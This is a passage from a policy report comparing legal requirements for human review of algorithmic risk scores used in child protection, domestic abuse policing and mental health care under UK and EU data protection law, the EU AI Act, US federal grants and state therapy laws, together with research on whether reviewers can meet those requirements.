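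Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that, for review to be genuine, reviewers need the authority to override a system and confidence that they will not be penalised for it. The ICO said that if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, similarly says that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

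A tool's label is a poor guide to whether a person meaningfully reviews its output. The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support when it often had no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Social services also describe almost every tool they buy as decision support.

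The definition also means that the four safeguards apply if software closes the nurse's report, but not if a supervisor closes it after reading the file and seriously considering a misleading score. The family could have fewer specific rights in the second case even if the score had determined the outcome.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older public law duty can fill the gap. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must ask himself the right legal question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq therefore thinks that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

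The first half of the Tameside duty, to ask the right question, may be even more useful here. English councils must make enquiries if they have reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Whether a court will remove the child within two years is a different question. A supervisor who closed a report solely because a model predicted that removal was unlikely could have asked the wrong question, however accurate the model was.

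Huq's proposal would be hard for families to use. Courts largely let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. A family would also have to know about the score and go to court.

Police follow a separate version of the new rules, which covers only decisions with an adverse effect. They may withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or another person's rights, provided that a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This exception is sensible in domestic abuse cases, because telling a man that the police have scored him could reveal that his partner has spoken to them.

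### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Data protection law focuses on the decision, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the software. It places duties on providers, who develop a system, and on deployers, who use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those built for the uses listed in Annex III.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

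- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers, such as police forces, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. Deployers must also generally tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, though special rules apply to police. Article 86 gives a person adversely affected by such a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

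These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, which could apply to a suicide risk model sold as a medical device.

The wording of Annex III fits some social service tools much better than others:

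| Use | Relevant entry | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Police score a woman's risk of another attack | Police assessment of a person's risk of becoming a crime victim | Yes, if the software counts as AI |
| Police score a man's risk of attacking again | Police assessment of the risk of reoffending | Yes, unless the score rests solely on profiling or personality traits, which the Act generally bans |
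| Software ranks emergency calls for police or ambulances | Emergency calls and dispatch | Yes |
| A hospital ranks emergency patients, including those in a mental health crisis | Emergency healthcare triage | Yes |
| A council decides which families qualify for support | Eligibility for essential public benefits and services | Probably |
| A child protection agency decides which reports to investigate | None that clearly applies | Probably not |

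The last row is the most surprising. A child protection score estimates a child's risk of becoming a victim, but the entry on victims covers only tools used by or for law enforcement authorities. The entry on public services concerns eligibility for help, and a family under investigation has usually not applied for any. An agency's lawyers could argue that this entry still applies, since an investigation is often how families get support. Without an amendment or a court ruling, though, the high-risk rules could cover a model when it allocates parenting classes but not when it selects families for investigation, which is the more intrusive use.

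The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A tool that transcribes an interview might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a risk score could not qualify.

### Whether a weighted questionnaire is AI

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. An explanatory passage excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". If a panel of experts assigns five points to strangulation and three to a threat to kill, a program that adds the points is probably not AI. DASH, which has no scoring rule, is even further from meeting the definition.

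A machine-learning model trained on past cases clearly infers, as the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system requires, but VioGén is harder to classify. Data on new attacks helped set the weights in at least one earlier version, so its rules were not defined by people alone, but the running software only adds fixed numbers. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from February 2025 exclude some simple statistical systems from the definition. Their treatment of linear and logistic regression leaves room for an agency to argue that its own model is exempt.

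The explanatory passage counts learning from data while building a system as a form of inference, so a formula with weights derived from past cases can probably qualify as AI. But this means two police forces could use forms with identical questions and points and still have different duties, because one derived its points from data and the other had a committee choose them. The duties would differ even though the source of the points makes no difference to the woman being assessed. Data protection law avoids this problem because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

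If VioGén is AI, its one-way override will need a justification, because Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output. The words "appropriate and proportionate" might allow the rule, since it protects women from officers who might lower a risk level because they lack the time or staff to act on it. The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so the question may not be urgent.

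### American grants for "decision support"

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR or the AI Act, and federal policy encourages predictive models in child welfare. President Trump's executive order *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, signed on 13 November 2025, directs the health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children, and direct federal money where it is most effective. The order does not mention human review and creates no rights enforceable in court.

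The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the department responsible for child welfare, has gone well beyond those purposes. Its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, also recommends predictive models for screening hotline reports, supervising investigations and monitoring families whose children remain at home. It describes the models as more accurate and consistent than manual tools, whose questions and weights it says have "minimal predictive accuracy". ACF acknowledges elsewhere that the models are no substitute for a strong workforce, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*.

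On 13 August 2026, ACF announced $6 million for ten jurisdictions: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). Each receives about $600,000 for a three-year pilot. Some will use models to triage hotline calls, and others to arrange foster placements or reduce paperwork. Alex Adams, who runs ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making" (*ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*).

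*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families' (ACF) notice inviting applications, requires every project to have a plan to monitor its model continuously. ACF expects the plan to cover how the agency will recalibrate the model's weights, set and evaluate risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides", and fit the model into existing practice. Applicants also earned marks for recognising that a model has to work alongside professional judgement.

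Parts of this are binding. The notice forms part of the award terms, recipients must report every six months, and federal staff review and approve plans before work begins. ACF can demand corrective action from a recipient that does not comply. But the terms do not require anyone to read a family's file before acting on a score, and the "opportunity" to override a score can exist without anyone using it. The terms also do not specify who may override, what that person must know or whether the agency must record the reason. They give families no right to learn or contest their score, though families keep any rights they have under other laws.

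To the extent the law allows, the notice also bars recipients from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. Yet it favors applicants with experience of equity considerations and requests information about their experience of reducing bias. It does not specify whether the ban covers comparing investigation rates for Black and white families, as was done in Allegheny. A recipient that avoided this comparison as a precaution could miss racial disparities in investigations, which are among the most important things to monitor.

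States can use predictive models without these grants. Adams told StateScoop that the federal government already pays half of certain state technology costs, with no fixed limit. A state that relies on that funding instead would not have to meet the grant notice's modest conditions on overrides and monitoring unless other rules imposed similar ones.

### State laws on AI in therapy

Some states have set firmer limits for mental health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administration and tasks such as preparing notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If the software records or transcribes a session, they need the client's written consent first.

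A therapist in Illinois may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans and recommendations, but a licensed professional has to review and approve them. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

This rule is clearer than most because it specifies who must review and when. It still does not define an adequate review, so a therapist who approves a treatment plan after ten seconds may have complied. The ban on detecting mental states could also prohibit useful checks, such as a program that listens to a session and warns the therapist of possible suicidal thoughts, even if the warning only prompts a question. A model that estimates suicide risk from old health records would be easier to defend, since it does not detect the patient's current mental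 state.

Nevada passed a similar law in June 2025. It bars providers from using AI directly in mental health care but allows them to use it for administrative work if they check the output. California's October 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. It does not require a person to read the conversation.

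### The review requirements compared

The table lists what each set of rules expressly requires. The EU and UK data protection columns cover only solely automated decisions, because the specific review rights do not apply to other decisions.

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since 2026 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US grant terms | Illinois therapy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Someone acting for the organisation | Someone acting for the organisation | Competent, trained staff with authority | Not specified | A licensed professional |
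| Before which action | None; review can follow the decision | None; review can follow the decision | None; oversight continues while the system is in use | Not specified | Before using an AI treatment plan or recommendation |
| With what information | Not specified | Not specified | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not specified | Not specified |
| With what power | To intervene | To intervene | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | "Clinical overrides", not defined | To approve or reject |
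| What is recorded | Evidence of compliance, but no set record of the review | Evidence of compliance, but no set record of the review | Automatic system logs | Progress reports every six months | Consent to recording, but no set record of the review |
| What the client may contest | The decision | The decision, with exceptions for police | No appeal, but a right to an explanation and to complain to a regulator | Nothing | No appeal, but they can complain to the state |

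The AI Act sets the most detailed requirements for the reviewer's abilities, while data protection law gives the client the most rights. A police force that scores a victim's risk in the EU will eventually have to comply with both, but a child protection agency may have to comply only with data protection law. None of the rules requires a reviewer to spend a minimum time on a case, speak to the person affected or give reasons for accepting a score.

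### Whether reviewers can do what the rules expect

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that staff be able to override an algorithm, and some tried to make oversight "meaningful", for instance by requiring explanations or training.

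His argument begins with evidence that people are bad at reviewing a tool's recommendations. They follow wrong recommendations and override right ones, sometimes in ways that increase racial disparities. Explanations often fail to help and can make people trust a wrong answer more. If so, a duty to review will leave in place the danger that justified it, while reassuring the public and making it easier for an agency to adopt an otherwise unacceptable tool. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the worker who approved the output instead of on the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it.

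Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it. Agencies that rely on human oversight would have to produce evidence that their staff can carry it out. The public would then be able to examine the proposal, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it.

The field evidence supports only part of his first step, since staff in Allegheny and Colorado used scores with some success. But Allegheny's screeners could check the records behind the score, and the Colorado teams had time to talk. The rules in the table don't guarantee reviewers either of these conditions.

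Another reply is that abolishing the duty would not lead to the public scrutiny Green wants. The UK relaxed its ban on solely automated decisions without requiring agencies to first prove that their tools work. A weak check may be better than none, particularly when a caller has reported something that is missing from the model's data. Green could answer that he only wants to stop agencies from treating human involvement as proof of safety, not to remove people from decisions.

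Defenders of human review can also argue that a victim-survivor has a claim to be heard, whether or not this makes the assessment more accurate. That argument supports a conversation with her more strongly than it supports the review most of these rules describe, in which an official she never meets looks at a score.

Johann Laux accepts much of Green's pessimism but wants to improve oversight instead of giving up on it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that the people overseeing AI may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, so institutions should check them too. For a child protection agency, this could mean having an outside team regularly re-examine a random sample of closed reports without knowing the scores.

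Later experiments suggest that "automation bias" is too simple a description of the problem. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to detect childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

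In a study reported in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Someone who sees one case at a time may be unable to notice a pattern of bias, since each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. Finding the pattern takes statistics on many cases, so it is a job for the agency rather than the worker reviewing a single file.

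Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and tended to make results worse when the AI alone was better.

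This is a serious problem for review duties, because a more accurate tool leaves the reviewer with fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. However, in many such experiments the person and the AI had much the same information, whereas a practitioner who has spoken to the mother has information the tool lacks. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt a reviewer who sees only the score and the file than one who has met the family.

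An agency can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them invented cases with known errors, a method that would also suit VioGén. It could mix these cases into the normal workload, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, if it kept them away from real families and gave staff time for the extra work. None of the rules in the table expressly requires such a test. The American grant terms come close, but the continuous monitoring they require is of the model, so an agency could meet them without measuring whether its overrides were right.
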